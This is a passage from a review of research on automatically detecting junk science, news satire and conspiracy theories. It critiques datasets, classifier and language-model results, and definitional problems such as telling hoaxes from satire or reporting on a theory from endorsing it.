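| Measure exaggeration | The article and the paper it reports | Overconfident preprint story |

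Some signs of pseudoscience are visible in the text. The McGill Office for Science and Society lists certainty, a single cause for all diseases, reliance on testimonials, and vague verbs. A supplement that "promotes the maintenance of healthy blood pressure", for example, may never have lowered anyone's blood pressure. Other signs are visible only in the cited paper, which may not have tested the product or may have tested it only on rats.

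An article's text alone cannot show whether research supports its claims. "A trial found that the extract halved migraine attacks" reads the same whether the trial involved 2,000 patients or 12 mice, or never took place. A large language model may identify a false claim without looking anything up, because its training data included the relevant research. That evidence still comes from outside the article, and it won't include retractions published after the data was collected.

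*Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (Wright, 2022) describes the three steps a program normally takes to check a claim against the literature. The program picks out claims worth checking, searches a trusted collection for evidence, and predicts whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. Some systems also write a justification. For the home remedy, the program would extract the claim that ginger tea cures migraine and look for trials.

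"Insufficient evidence" may be the most important verdict when checking for junk science, though it is usually a disappointing one in fact-checking. Subbiah and colleagues' definition covers a claim that an article presents as established but that a thorough search fails to support, even if the claim later turns out to be true. It is hard to know whether the search was thorough, because the collection searched may lack the relevant paper.

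Seidlmayer, Galke and Förstner (2025), in *Four Shades of Life Sciences*, object to this kind of checking. They doubt that any collection can serve as a standard of truth, because scientific findings are often disputed or soon out of date. They add that a program that checks isolated statements will miss an article that misleads by leaving something out. Both objections are stronger against a program that only labels claims true or false than against one that shows readers the papers it found.

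### Measuring exaggeration

Wright criticizes true-or-false verdicts for a different reason, which is that they miss small changes between a paper and its news coverage. He proposes finding passages in the two texts that discuss the same information, then measuring how the information changes. Suppose a paper reports that coffee drinkers had fewer strokes, and a newspaper's headline is "Coffee prevents strokes". Both concern the same finding, but the headline presents an association as a cause. Wright applies this approach to press releases about health research and uses it to compare media outlets and social media accounts.

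Exaggeration often starts before journalists are involved. Petroc Sumner and colleagues (2014), in the *BMJ*, compared 462 press releases from British universities with the papers they described, and found that 33% of the releases made exaggerated causal claims and 40% gave exaggerated advice. A detector that compared news only with press releases would miss this exaggeration when a reporter repeated the release accurately.

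A program that compares an article with its paper measures faithfulness to the paper, so an accurate report of a worthless study gets a perfect score. The magazine article about the retracted study would pass, and the page about ginger tea would get no score because it cites no paper. Measuring exaggeration is therefore most useful for mainstream science news, which usually starts from real research, and least useful for the websites that OpenSources tags as junk science.

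### Four Shades of Life Sciences

Seidlmayer and colleagues chose the first task, recognising style. Their dataset has 2,603 full-length texts on 14 topics, from 17 sources.

| Class | Texts | Average length (characters) | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific | 687 | 30,136 | PubMed Central, a repository of journal articles |
| Vernacular | 715 | 5,301 | MedlinePlus, Harvard Health, WebMD, Mayo Clinic, *Men's Health*, *Women's Health* |
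| Alternative scientific | 667 | 14,424 | Journals of homeopathy and of complementary and anthroposophic medicine |
| Disinformative | 534 | 8,454 | Mercola, the Natural News and Health Impact News networks, InfoWars health pages |

Seidlmayer and colleagues define disinformation as deliberately misleading, but their labels are based on each article's source, and nobody checked the individual articles for falsehood or intent. The researchers chose websites that experts had already identified as unreliable, such as Joseph Mercola's. The US Food and Drug Administration has warned Mercola four times about false claims for products.

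To stop programs from learning topics instead of style, Seidlmayer and colleagues took roughly equal numbers of texts on each topic from every class. They also removed disclaimers, author biographies and sign-up messages that could identify a website.

The best model was BioBERT, a version of BERT trained on biomedical papers. It reached an F1 of 0.984 using only the first 512 tokens (words or parts of words) of each text, the usual limit for BERT models, and 0.986 using up to 2,500 tokens split into overlapping pieces. A linear support vector machine, which like logistic regression gives each word a weight, scored about 0.97. Mistral 7B, a language model much larger than BioBERT, scored 0.964 after fine-tuning.

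Seidlmayer and colleagues also tested models without fine-tuning, by sorting the models' numerical representations of the texts into four clusters. Accuracy ranged from 2% to 45%, and they concluded that fine-tuning was essential. But random guessing would score about 25%. The clustering method numbers its clusters arbitrarily, and a score as low as 2% suggests that nobody matched those numbers to the classes before calculating accuracy. If so, these results don't show how well these models separated the texts.

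Much of the task is easy, which makes the high scores after training less impressive. The words "abstract", "introduction" and "references" help to identify journal articles, and "homeopathic" has the largest weight reported for the support vector machine. Separating vernacular texts from disinformative ones is the part of the task closest to detecting junk science, since both address ordinary readers. In that comparison, "says" strongly indicates the vernacular class, whose articles often quote experts, while "your" and the "re" of "you're" indicate disinformation.

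Some of these words may have a real connection with evidence, since a magazine that quotes a named specialist has at least consulted one. But "doctors" and "researchers" point towards disinformation, and "university" and "journal" towards alternative science, so mentioning experts does not show that a text is sound. Other words typical of the disinformation name narrower topics that the balancing did not remove, such as the weedkiller glyphosate and the vaccine Gardasil.

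Seidlmayer and colleagues tested an earlier version of the model on 511 texts about climate change, pandemics and urine, topics absent from its training data, to find out whether it had merely learned topics. Average F1 was 0.89, compared with 0.88 on a standard test set. F1 fell in the two classes that matter most here, from 0.89 to 0.83 for the disinformative class and from 0.83 to 0.75 for the vernacular class, but rose from 0.84 to 0.96 for the alternative class. Seidlmayer and colleagues do not explain why this version scored 0.88 on the standard test when the main experiment gave 0.98.

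All the new texts came from sources the model had seen in training, so it could still have been recognising each publisher's style. Seidlmayer and colleagues recommend testing on unseen sources, and they could do this with their existing data by leaving a publisher such as Mercola or WebMD out of training. The scientific class would be harder to test because all its texts come from one repository.

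### Language models and distrusted genres

A language model may also label a genuine article as fake because of its genre. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) tested this by having four models classify genuine celebrity stories and hard news, such as politics and crime, as real or fake from the text alone. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate of false alarms was 10.1 percentage points higher for celebrity stories than for hard news, and GPT-5.2's was 8.8 points higher. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable difference.

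Tone does not seem to have been the main cause, because rewriting the entertainment stories in the style of hard news had small and inconsistent effects. In the errors Lai examined, the models often treated claims about private lives as impossible to verify, or entertainment journalism as a weaker kind of source. Telling DeepSeek that it was a fact-checker for entertainment news roughly halved its false alarms without noticeably reducing the number of fake stories it caught, but the same instruction did little for GPT-5.2.

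Lai did not test science news, so it is unclear whether models treat it the same way. They might, because so much junk science concerns herbs, diets and gut bacteria that a model could learn to flag sound articles on those subjects as junk too. A useful test would report false alarms separately for each subject, as Lai did for each genre.

The opposite risk is that a detector misses bad science because it looks respectable. Lai cites a 2023 experiment in which using language models to rewrite fake news in the style of reputable outlets cut the F1 of leading detectors by up to 38%. Promoters of pseudoscience can also make their claims look respectable by publishing them in journals. The McGill Office for Science and Society notes that some journals will publish anything for a fee and others exist specifically for homeopathy. A detector that treats an abstract and a list of references as signs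 of good science would classify papers in these journals as sound.

### Bad evidence or health vocabulary

Subbiah and colleagues' junk science detector lost less accuracy on unfamiliar websites than their other detectors did, possibly because health vocabulary varies little between websites. Its negative training examples were hate speech, propaganda, satire and average news, with no separate class of sound health reporting, so it may have been able to identify junk science just by recognising that an article was about remedies.

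In one example, a student labelled an article about apple cider vinegar as junk science and marked a sentence praising its benefits for digestion and metabolism. The detector assigned the same label, but it relied mostly on the words "apple cider vinegar" and "health benefits", along with "amazing" and "daily". Nearly all of these words could also appear in a report of a careful trial of vinegar.

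Better negative examples would make this shortcut less useful. They should cover the same remedies as the junk science articles and address the same kind of reader, as the vernacular texts in Four Shades of Life Sciences do. The test articles should come from sources not used in training.

Edited pairs of articles would be more revealing. One edit could replace the story about the aunt in the ginger tea page with three large trials, keeping the subject and the chatty tone. The page's junk science score should then fall if the detector has learned something about evidence, but it will hardly change if the detector has learned health vocabulary. A second edit could keep the aunt's story and rewrite the page in the style of a medical journal. The score should stay high, because the evidence is as bad as before.

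A detector could pass both tests and still fail to flag an article that cites three trials that never took place. To measure how often that matters, researchers would need specialists who had read the cited papers to label articles, including faithful reports of bad studies. These labels would cost far more than website ratings, but they would let researchers count the unsound articles that a program misses when it reads only the text.

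## Satire: false statements that are not meant to deceive

A story in The Onion, the American satirical newspaper, can be as false as anything on a junk science website, but its writers do not expect anyone to believe it. News satire imitates news and contains untrue statements that its author expects readers to recognise as untrue. Telling it from real news mostly means recognising that a story is absurd. Hoaxes are harder to tell from satire because they are also untrue imitations of news, and the difference is whether the author wants readers to believe the story.

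### Three conditions and three hard cases

Not every definition includes all three conditions. *Automatic Satire Detection* (Burfoot and Baldwin, 2009) defines a satirical article as one that deliberately exposes real people, organisations or events to ridicule, so an ironic column with accurate facts would qualify. *SaRoCo* (Rogoz, Găman and Ionescu, 2021) comes closer to including all three, describing news satire as fictional stories in the form of journalism whose irony, parody or exaggeration reveals what they are.

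The three conditions do not require humour or social criticism, which dictionary definitions of satire usually include, so they also cover a newspaper's April Fools' story. They exclude a television programme that jokes about accurate facts, although Tandoc and colleagues would call that satire too.

| Case | Imitates news | Untrue | Author expects readers to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoax site with a disclaimer in small print | Yes | Yes | No |
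| Satirical story copied without its source | Yes | Yes | The writer did, but the person who copied it may not |
| Partisan mockery that some readers believe | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Golbeck, Mauriello and colleagues (2018), in *Fake News vs Satire*, found many fake news websites with a note at the bottom of the page calling the content satire. Nothing in the articles was satirical, and the note was there as an excuse in case anyone accused the site of publishing fake news. Levi, Hosseini and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Nuances in Fake News vs. Satire*, describe a financial motive as well. Publishers' advertising income depends on reach, and Facebook at the time limited the reach of fake news but not of satire. A publisher who wanted readers to get the joke would have no reason to hide the note. Molina, Sundar and colleagues suggest checking a website for a disclaimer, which therefore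 works only if the person checking also considers how visible the disclaimer is.

When someone copies a satirical story without its source, the copy may no longer be satire, even though the words are the same. It is a hoax if the person removed the source to fool people, and an honest mistake if they believed the story. A program that reads only the text has to give the original and both kinds of copy the same label.

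Audiences do not always take partisan satire as its author expects. In *The Colbert Report*, the comedian Stephen Colbert played a conservative commentator. Heather LaMarre and colleagues found in 2009 that conservative viewers tended to think he meant what he said, while liberal viewers tended to recognise the satire. The programme met the third condition for both groups, because that condition concerns the author. Facebook's rule was based on the audience instead. It accepted a post as satire if the publisher was known for satire, or if a reasonable person would recognise irony or humour with a social message. This avoids guessing at motives, but reasonable people with different politics may disagree about whether something is a joke.

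### What the text leaves out

A text does not contain its author's expectations or much of what makes a joke work. For example, a foreigner would read the invented headline "Minister promises trains will run on time from Monday" as transport news, but commuters who have heard the same promise every January could read it as satire. The writer relies on readers to know about the earlier promises, and explaining them would spoil the joke.

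Whether a statement is true can depend on when someone reads it. Golbeck and colleagues' collection of fake stories includes one claiming Twitter had banned Donald Trump, which they disproved with a link to his active account. Twitter did ban him in January 2021, so the same headline would have been accurate then.

Some researchers deliberately remove even more context. Rogoz and colleagues replaced every name in their 55,608 Romanian articles with a placeholder, because satirical outlets often mock the same few politicians and a program could otherwise learn to treat a particular name as a sign of satire. But a joke or a news story can depend on the name that was removed. One ordinary news headline in their collection no longer shows what the Bulgarian prime minister "has".

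Ten Romanian readers still classified an average of 87% of 200 such headlines correctly, compared with 68% for the better of two neural networks. The readers recognised 95% of the real headlines but only 80% of the satirical ones. Rogoz and colleagues suggest that people look for signs of satire and assume a headline is real if they find none. The readers couldn't rely on names either, so their advantage probably came from knowing Romania and what its news normally sounds like.

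### Four cues

This invented story has four cues typical of satire: "Sources confirmed Tuesday that Westford council has unanimously voted to move the River Wen, which councillors described as frankly inconvenient. At press time, the river was preparing an appeal."

The most obvious cue is an absurd combination of ordinary things. Councils and rivers both appear often in real news, but a story in which a council votes to move an inconvenient river and the river appeals is absurd. Burfoot and Baldwin tried to detect such combinations by measuring whether an article mentions a person, place or organisation in an unlikely context. This measure will also flag some real news, since editors like unusual events.

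Satirical articles use phrases such as "Sources confirmed Tuesday" and "At press time" to mimic the formal way reporters attribute information, even for events that need no confidential source, such as a public vote. Real journalists use the same phrases, so a program that counts words cannot tell the parody from the original. It would have to detect that the solemn wording does not suit the subject.

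Adverbs such as "unanimously" and "frankly" can exaggerate a statement or make it sound pompous. Horne and Adalı (2017), in *This Just In*, found that satire had as many adverbs as fake news and more than real news. Levi and colleagues compared satire with fake news and found that adverbs indicated fake news. An article with many adverbs is therefore less likely to be ordinary reporting, but it is not necessarily satire.

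The last line of a satirical story often goes further than the rest, as when the river appeals. Levi and colleagues describe an earlier system that looked for this by comparing the last sentence with the first and with the rest of the article. Their own analysis used Coh-Metrix, a program that measures how well a text holds together. Neighbouring sentences were more similar in meaning in fake news than in satire, as one would expect if satirists like to change direction suddenly.

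Programs often learn cruder cues than these. Rogoz and colleagues found that one of their networks relied on slang, insults and popular sayings more than on irony or exaggeration, and that it associated statistics and legal terms with real news. *Fake or Real?* (2020), a study of Arabic satire, also lists profanity and slang among the features that earlier research found useful. A program that relied on these cues would miss a deadpan story like the one about the river.

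### From 2009 to 2017

Burfoot and Baldwin introduced satirical news detection as a task in 2009. They used 4,000 real newswire articles and 233 satirical ones, which they chose by hand to match the real articles' topics. Their classifier was a support vector machine, and adding features designed for satire clearly improved its performance. Because so few of the articles were satirical, a program that labeled every article real would have been right 94.5% of the time.

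By 2016, a system using only five language features could separate satire from real news with 90% accuracy, according to Horne and Adalı. That year, Dan Goldwasser and Xiao Zhang argued that word patterns were the wrong approach. They treated satire detection as a common-sense problem, in which a program has to work out that the people in a story would not behave as described.

Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Satirical News Detection and Analysis using Attention Mechanism and Linguistic Features*, observed that the cues to satire are often concentrated in a few paragraphs. A satirical story may read like ordinary news for most of its length, so averaging over the whole text can hide the evidence. Their neural network used attention to learn how much weight to give each paragraph. They tested it on 16,249 satirical articles from 14 websites and 168,780 real news articles. *Fake or Real?* reported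 that another neural network reached 98.2% accuracy in 2018.

Such scores may partly reflect how well a program recognizes the outlets. In 2019, McHardy and colleagues tried to prevent this by training a German-language detector to ignore which outlet an article came from. Later researchers tested detectors on outlets missing from the training data, and their results varied widely. Ionescu and Chifu (2021) reached 96.5% accuracy in French in *FreSaDa*, while Rogoz and colleagues reached 73% in Romanian.

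The French test may have been easier. The collection came from four websites, two of them satirical, so the program only had to separate one unfamiliar satirical outlet from one unfamiliar newspaper. Ionescu and Chifu also left names in the text. The Romanian network scored 82% on the validation set, which came from other unfamiliar outlets, so its score depended heavily on which outlets the articles came from. On the test set, 87.5% of the articles it flagged were satire, but it flagged only 52.5% of the satirical articles.

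### Is fake news more like satire than like real news?

Horne and Adalı added fake news to the comparison, using three datasets. They defined real news as true stories from trusted outlets, fake news as false stories from sites that try to mislead, and satire as stories from sites that openly call themselves satirical.

| Dataset | Real | Fake | Satirical |
|---|---|---|---|
| BuzzFeed's list of popular election stories on Facebook in 2016 | 36 | 35 | 0 |
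| Political news from 24 outlets | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Burfoot and Baldwin's collection | 4,000 | 0 | 233 |

Only the political dataset has all three classes. Its fake stories came from eight sites on Zimdars's list, each of which had published at least one story that a fact-checker rated false.

Horne and Adalı measured three groups of features in the headlines and the articles. Stylistic features included word types, punctuation, quotations and words in capitals. Complexity features included sentence length, reading level and vocabulary richness (the type-token ratio). Psychological features were mostly counts of words related to topics such as emotion, certainty and risk. They tested which features differed significantly between the classes, then trained a support vector machine on just four of them. Its accuracy on the political dataset is given below; guessing would score 50%.

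| Text | Fake or real | Satirical or real | Satirical or fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article | 71% | 91% | 67% |
| Headline | 78% | 75% | 55% |

Fake news and satire both used shorter words, fewer nouns, fewer quotations and more adverbs than real news. Horne and Adalı concluded that fake news resembles satire more than it resembles real news. They suggested that fake news persuades by association instead of argument, with a headline that links a famous name to a shocking claim for people who will not read further. One fake headline begins "BREAKING BOMBSHELL: NYPD Blows Whistle on New Hillary Emails" and then lists five kinds of crime. They did not test this theory on readers.

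The evidence that fake news resembles satire more than real news is much stronger for headlines than for articles. For articles, the program separated fake from real news with 71% accuracy and fake news from satire with 67%, a difference of six articles in 150. Of the 25 article features that differed between the classes, fake news matched satire on ten and real news on eight. In headlines, fake news matched satire on five of 12 features and real news on one.

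The choice of features also made satire and fake news harder to separate. Three of the four headline features the program used had shown no significant difference between satire and fake news, so its 55% accuracy on headlines was almost inevitable. Two of the four article features, nouns and quotations, had also shown no significant difference. Other features might have worked better. For example, satire contained more swear words and more uses of "I" than fake news, and had a higher reading level.

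Two other findings are doubtful. The paper describes fake news as repetitive, but reports a higher type-token ratio for it than for real news, which by the paper's own definition means a more varied vocabulary. Satirical articles were the shortest in the political dataset but longer than real news in Burfoot and Baldwin's collection, so length may depend more on the outlet than on whether the article is satire.

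### Separating satire from hoaxes

Golbeck and colleagues built a dataset for telling satire from fake news. It has 283 fake and 203 satirical stories, all about American politics between January 2016 and October 2017, so it should not be possible to tell the two kinds apart by topic. No website supplied more than five stories. For every fake story, the researchers found a reliable article or other evidence that disproved it. A second researcher checked each story, and the two agreed 84% of the time (kappa = 0.69).

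The dataset leaves out borderline cases, including any story judged to fall between satire and fake news. This makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes the stories that a platform would most need help with, so scores on this dataset probably overstate how well a detector would work in everyday use.

A simple word-count classifier was 79.1% accurate, compared with 58% for calling every story fake. It recognised 81% of the fake stories and 76% of the satirical ones. Vocabulary therefore gives some indication of whether a story aims to deceive, even when the subject is the same.

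The researchers also labelled each story's themes. More than two thirds of the stories attacked a person or group in exaggerated terms, which was common in both fake news and satire. Conspiracy theories and sensational crimes were more common in fake news, while aliens and other paranormal themes were more common in satire, though rare in both. At least two themes appeared in 55.5% of fake stories, compared with 27.6% of satirical ones. An exaggerated attack came with a conspiracy theory in 27% of fake stories and 9% of satirical ones.

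Levi and colleagues tried to improve on these results with the same stories. A fine-tuned BERT model reached an F1 of 0.78 using the headline and article together, 0.62 using only the article, and 0.61 using only the headline. These scores appear to be for the satire class. If so, labeling every story satire would score 0.59, which means the headline-only model had learned very little.

They report that BERT significantly improved on the word-count method, which scored 0.67 when they repeated the experiment. But they could not reproduce the original result, perhaps because they used different software. Golbeck and colleagues had reported an F1 of 0.75 for satire and 0.79 averaged over both classes, so BERT may have been no better than the original word-count method.

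Levi and colleagues report an F1 of 0.74 for a classifier based on Coh-Metrix, but their precision of 0.72 and recall of 0.66 would give an F1 of about 0.69. The classifier's main advantage is that researchers can see which features matter. Satire used more first-person pronouns, while fake news used more passive verbs with no stated agent. Levi and colleagues also concluded that satire is harder to read than fake news, which agrees with Horne and Adalı's finding about reading level.

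Chhetri, Das and Chowdhury (2026), in *WISE*, used far more data, with 20,000 post titles from Reddit, half of them satire. They compared ten language models of the BERT type. MiniLM was the most accurate, at 87.6%, but its lead of 0.2 percentage points over RoBERTa was much smaller than the variation between test runs. Even a model with about 4 million parameters, less than 4% of BERT's size, was right 82% of the time, so much of the difference between the two classes must be fairly easy to detect.

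Chhetri and colleagues tested their models on short titles about many subjects, while earlier scores, mostly in the 70s and low 80s, came from full articles about American politics. This makes it hard to tell whether their result is the substantial improvement they present it as. Their "fake news" consists of posts from two classes in an existing dataset, "misleading" and "manipulated" content. A post can belong to the manipulated class because somebody edited its picture, but the models had only the titles. A program could do well on this test without being able to tell a hoax from a joke, by learning how people title different kinds of Reddit post.

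### Language models as satire detectors

Large language models contain far more information about the world than these smaller classifiers, so they might detect absurdity better. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues, 2026) tested them on single sentences from Romanian satire and real news. Code-mixed sentences combine two languages, as bilingual speakers often do. The researchers used software to mix English, German, French or Italian into 13,873 Romanian sentences that people had labelled individually.

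A false positive here is a factual sentence that the model labels as satire, and a false negative is a satirical sentence that it labels as factual. The prompted models received an instruction but no examples.

| Model | False positives | False negatives | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, prompted | 48.5% | 10.1% | 71% |
| GPT-5 mini, prompted | 27.8% | 32.6% | 70% |
| Gemma 4 31B, prompted | 40.6% | 19.1% | 70% |
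| Gemma 4 31B, fine-tuned | 22.2% | 21.7% | 78% |

GPT-6 Luna found nine tenths of the satire, but it also flagged almost half of the factual sentences as satire. The three prompted models were about equally good overall and differed mainly in how often they answered "satire". If one sentence in ten were satirical, about 17% of the sentences GPT-6 Luna flagged would be satire at these error rates.

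GPT-6 Luna's rates were almost the same on the original Romanian sentences, at 46.6% and 10.0%, so mixing languages was not its main problem. The sentences had no names or surrounding text, and a sentence from a satirical article may be ordinary by itself. The prompt also described the model as an expert in detecting satire, which may have made it more likely to label sentences as satire.

Smădu and colleagues examined the written reasoning of RoLlama, a smaller model adapted for Romanian, to see why it made mistakes. It classified the remark "Prompt, as always!" as ironic, although the annotators had labelled it factual. It also classified an enthusiastic sentence about a revolutionary invention as satire because the tone was so positive. Someone who knew the speaker or the invention could have judged both sentences more easily.

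More powerful models did no better on a smaller set of 391 mixed sentences that people had checked for quality. GPT-6 Astra had a macro F1 of 58%, GPT-5 had 61%, and the fine-tuned Gemma had 73%. But all 391 were variations on 50 original sentences, far too few to rank the models reliably. Fine-tuning seems to help more than size here, perhaps because, as with clickbait, the model learns the annotators' habits.

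### Satire repeated as fact

In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, showed a user a claim that geologists recommend eating at least one small rock a day. The advice came from a joke article in The Onion. Liz Reid, Google's head of search, explained that hardly anyone had written seriously on the subject, and that a geological software company had republished the joke on its website. A list of satirical outlets would have identified the original article but missed this copy. Google responded by limiting satire and humour in AI Overviews, but it still has to recognise them to do so.

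*Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation* (Gupta, Liu and Joshi, 2026) tested whether language models understand what a satirical article is about. It used 500 articles from The Onion and 500 from The Betoota Advocate, an Australian satirical website. The models could search the web first, then had to name the real event, person or behaviour that each article was mocking and explain how the satire worked. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored their answers from 1 to 5.

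Four small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, were poor at naming the target. On the Australian articles, their average scores with a basic prompt ranged from 1.7 to 2.0. They often repeated invented people and events as if they were real, even though the task made clear that the articles were satire. Two much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 4.1 and 4.5 on a sample of 100 Australian articles. They mostly answered without searching, so they probably already had enough information about Australia or could infer the target from the text.

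The researchers also tried a prompt based on the unreliable narrator, an idea from literary theory. A satirical article has a narrator who reports events seriously and an implied author who thinks something else. In one Betoota story, a woman takes a break from scrolling on her phone to announce that she will read 20 books this year. The narrator presents this as a serious change, while the implied author expects her to go back to her phone. The researchers prompted the model to describe both views and explain how the difference between them creates the satire.

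This improved the small models' explanations in 16 of 17 comparisons and made little difference to the GPT-5.6 models, which already scored close to 5. But a prompt with the same four steps and no mention of a narrator usually worked better, so most of the benefit came from breaking the task into steps. The scores are uncertain because Gemini had no verified answers to compare with. On a sample of 50 answers, its scores for the target and the explanation correlated with those of three human annotators but were generally lower.

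The GPT-5.6 models' high scores do not show that they would avoid Google's mistake. Gupta and colleagues asked them what each article was satirising, which revealed that it was satire, whereas a search assistant has to detect satire among its sources without being told.

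## Conspiracy theories: explanations by a secret plot

People who write about conspiracy theories, unlike satirists, usually mean what they write. But they may be promoting a theory, reporting that others believe it or refuting it, and a program has to tell these apart even when the wording is nearly the same. Some theories turn out to be true, so researchers have to decide whether to count those as conspiracy theories.

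### The neutral and pejorative definitions

*What Is a Conspiracy Theory?* (Cassam, 2023) describes a conspiracy as a secret joint effort by a few people to cause harm or break the law. On the neutral definition, which the philosopher M R. X. Dentith defends, a conspiracy theory is any explanation of an event that cites a conspiracy as an important cause. This definition covers the accepted accounts of the Gunpowder Plot of 1605 and the attacks of 11 September 2001, because it leaves open whether the explanation is true. Charles Pigden, another defender, accepts the odd consequence that everyone who knows some history is a conspiracy theorist. Researchers who study the media usually add the condition that the plotters are powerful.

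The pejorative definition also requires that believers accept the explanation despite the evidence against it. This is closer to everyday usage, since people don't usually call a history teacher a conspiracy theorist for describing the Gunpowder Plot.

Brian Keeley started much of the modern debate in 1999 by asking how to separate warranted conspiracy theories from unwarranted ones. He argued that a theory becomes less plausible the longer it goes without proof, because its supporters must assume that more and more officials and journalists are in on the plot. He also proposed five criteria, such as whether the theory ties together seemingly unrelated events, though real plots can connect such events too. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories*, he admitted that the criteria were not adequate.

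Generalists think that being a conspiracy theory counts against a theory, while particularists judge each theory on its own evidence. Dentith is a particularist, and Hagen (2022), in *A Bibliography and Brief History of the Philosophy of Conspiracy Theories*, calls particularism the dominant approach. Cassam, a critic of particularism, argued in a 2019 book that conspiracy theories, in the everyday sense, are mainly political propaganda, which would make the conspiracy category of news part of the propaganda category.

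In *Is there anything wrong with "conspiracy theories"?*, Boudry and Napolitano (2023) urge philosophers to drop the debate because either side can win it by choosing a suitable definition. Dentith and Cassam could agree about the evidence for every plot and still disagree about which explanations to call conspiracy theories. For anyone labelling articles, however, the choice of definition affects which articles get the label.

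### Four test cases

The table applies both definitions to three invented articles and to a report on Watergate, in which President Nixon and his aides covered up their links to a 1972 burglary at the Democratic Party's offices.

| Article | Neutral definition | Pejorative definition |
|---|---|---|
| A 1974 report on the Watergate cover-up | Yes | No |
| A report debunking the claim that the moon landings were faked | No, though it describes a conspiracy theory | No |
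| An investigation that uses internal emails to show that large companies secretly fixed prices | Yes | No |
| An article that blames a slow flood response on incompetent officials | No | No |

The only two articles that count as conspiracy theories under either definition are accurate investigative journalism. Subbiah and colleagues' definition requires only a covert and influential group, whether or not the account is accurate, so an annotator who followed it literally would label both articles. Zimdars's tag is pejorative, since it is for websites that promote "kooky" theories. A detector trained on her tags may therefore learn a different concept from the one the annotators apply.

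The pejorative definition gives more sensible answers, but applying it requires evidence from outside the article, as with junk science. In the autumn of 1972 the White House was denying any involvement in the Watergate burglary, and readers had much less reason to believe in a cover-up than they did two years later. A program that reads only the article's text can't take that evidence into account.

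At least one prompt for detecting conspiracy theories has included real collusion as an example. *Conspiracy Frame* (Campana Piva, Ashraf and colleagues, 2026) gave Llama models six labelled texts as examples. One of the four labelled "conspiratorial" was a US Justice Department announcement that it was seizing 32 internet domains used in a Russian influence operation. The label is defensible on a neutral definition, since the announcement does describe a covert plan by a powerful group. But a model that learned from it might flag a good deal of reporting on foreign interference, including research on campaigns like Storm-1516.

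Another approach is to look for differences in how the stories are built. *An automated pipeline for the discovery of conspiracy and conspiracy theory narrative frameworks* (Tangherlini, Shahsavari and colleagues, 2020) compared news and blog posts about a real plot, Bridgegate, and an imaginary one, Pizzagate. In Bridgegate, associates of New Jersey's governor closed lanes to a busy bridge in 2013 to punish a local mayor. Pizzagate was the false claim that leading Democrats ran a child trafficking ring from a Washington pizzeria. The Bridgegate story stayed within one area of life, New Jersey politics, while the Pizzagate story relied on supposed hidden knowledge to link otherwise unrelated areas.

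Tangherlini and colleagues suggest that this difference could help analysts tell conspiracy theories from real conspiracies. They also suggest that a conspiracy theory's story settles quickly, while the account of a real plot keeps developing, perhaps because investigators keep finding new facts. Both ideas are hypotheses, because they rest on only one conspiracy theory and one real conspiracy. Either test would need many articles published over time, so it could not classify a single article on the day it appeared.

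### Mentioning a theory and endorsing it

Suppose a dam has burst, and four writers comment on it:

- "Officials blew up the dam to clear the valley for developers."
- "Some residents believe that officials blew up the dam to clear the valley for developers."
- "Engineers have ruled out the claim that officials blew up the dam to clear the valley for developers."
- "Why won't officials let anyone near the dam? Who wants that land?"

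The first three contain almost the same words, but only the first endorses the theory. The fourth promotes the theory without stating it. A program that has learned to associate exploding dams and scheming officials with conspiracy theories will flag the first three and may miss the fourth.

Spanakis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) call this kind of false alarm the "Reporter Trap" in *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2026 Task 10*. It is especially serious for news because newspapers mostly mention conspiracy theories to report or refute them. If 900 of 1,000 articles about a theory reported or refuted it, a detector that wrongly flagged 8% of those 900 would mislabel 72 articles as spreading it.

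Verbs such as "believe" and "claimed" help distinguish reporting on a conspiracy theory from promoting it, since they attribute the theory to someone else. But promoters also quote believers, often with approval, so a reader may have to look at the rest of the article to see what the writer thinks.

### Conspiratorial and critical writing

Detectors also have to distinguish people who allege a plot from people who merely disagree with the authorities. In *What Distinguishes Conspiracy from Critical Narratives?*, Korenčić, Chulvi and colleagues (2024) studied this in COVID-19 messages on Telegram, a messaging service with little moderation. They collected messages from 2,273 public channels that opposed mainstream views on the pandemic, then selected 5,000 in English and 5,000 in Spanish.

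Expert linguists labelled each message as conspiratorial or critical. Critical messages attribute events to impersonal or systemic causes, such as a rushed approval process, while conspiratorial messages attribute them to a secret group acting on purpose. A message that vaccines are ineffective or have hidden side effects is critical. It becomes conspiratorial if it says that somebody designed the vaccine to kill, that the pandemic is fake, or that people who deny the plot are part of it. A critical message can describe opponents as irrational, but it doesn't treat them as an enemy.

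A few words can decide whether a message is labelled critical or conspiratorial. Korenčić and colleagues use a Spanish message as an example of a conspiratorial one. It blames a vaccine for a heart attack the day after the injection and adds that health workers know about it, which implies that they are collaborating. Without that remark, the message would be critical, as would a doctor's report of the same suspicion about side effects.

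Three people labelled each message, and in English their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.79 for the conspiracy label and 0.60 for the critical label. The best English detector, a fine-tuned DeBERTa model, had an F1 of 0.88 for conspiratorial messages and 0.94 for critical ones. On conspiratorial messages, annotators averaged 0.82 when scored against each other and reached 0.91 when scored against the majority label. The models did worse in Spanish, with F1 scores of 0.80 and 0.89, although the annotators agreed slightly more in Spanish than in English.

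The English detector missed 10% of conspiratorial messages and wrongly flagged 7% of critical ones. Critical messages were about twice as common, so one in eight of the messages it flagged was critical. In Spanish, the share was more than one in five. Korenčić and colleagues consider wrongly flagging critical messages harmful because it may push people who were only asking questions towards conspiracy communities. They cite evidence that contact with members of these communities is the best predictor of joining one, though this does not show that a wrong label has the same effect.

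Conspiratorial messages contained more words related to anger and violence than critical ones. They were also more likely to name both people who help the authorities and people who resist them (18% of conspiratorial messages and 9% of critical ones), which Korenčić and colleagues treat as a sign of conflict between groups. Because there were more critical messages, a message that named both sides was about equally likely to be conspiratorial or critical.

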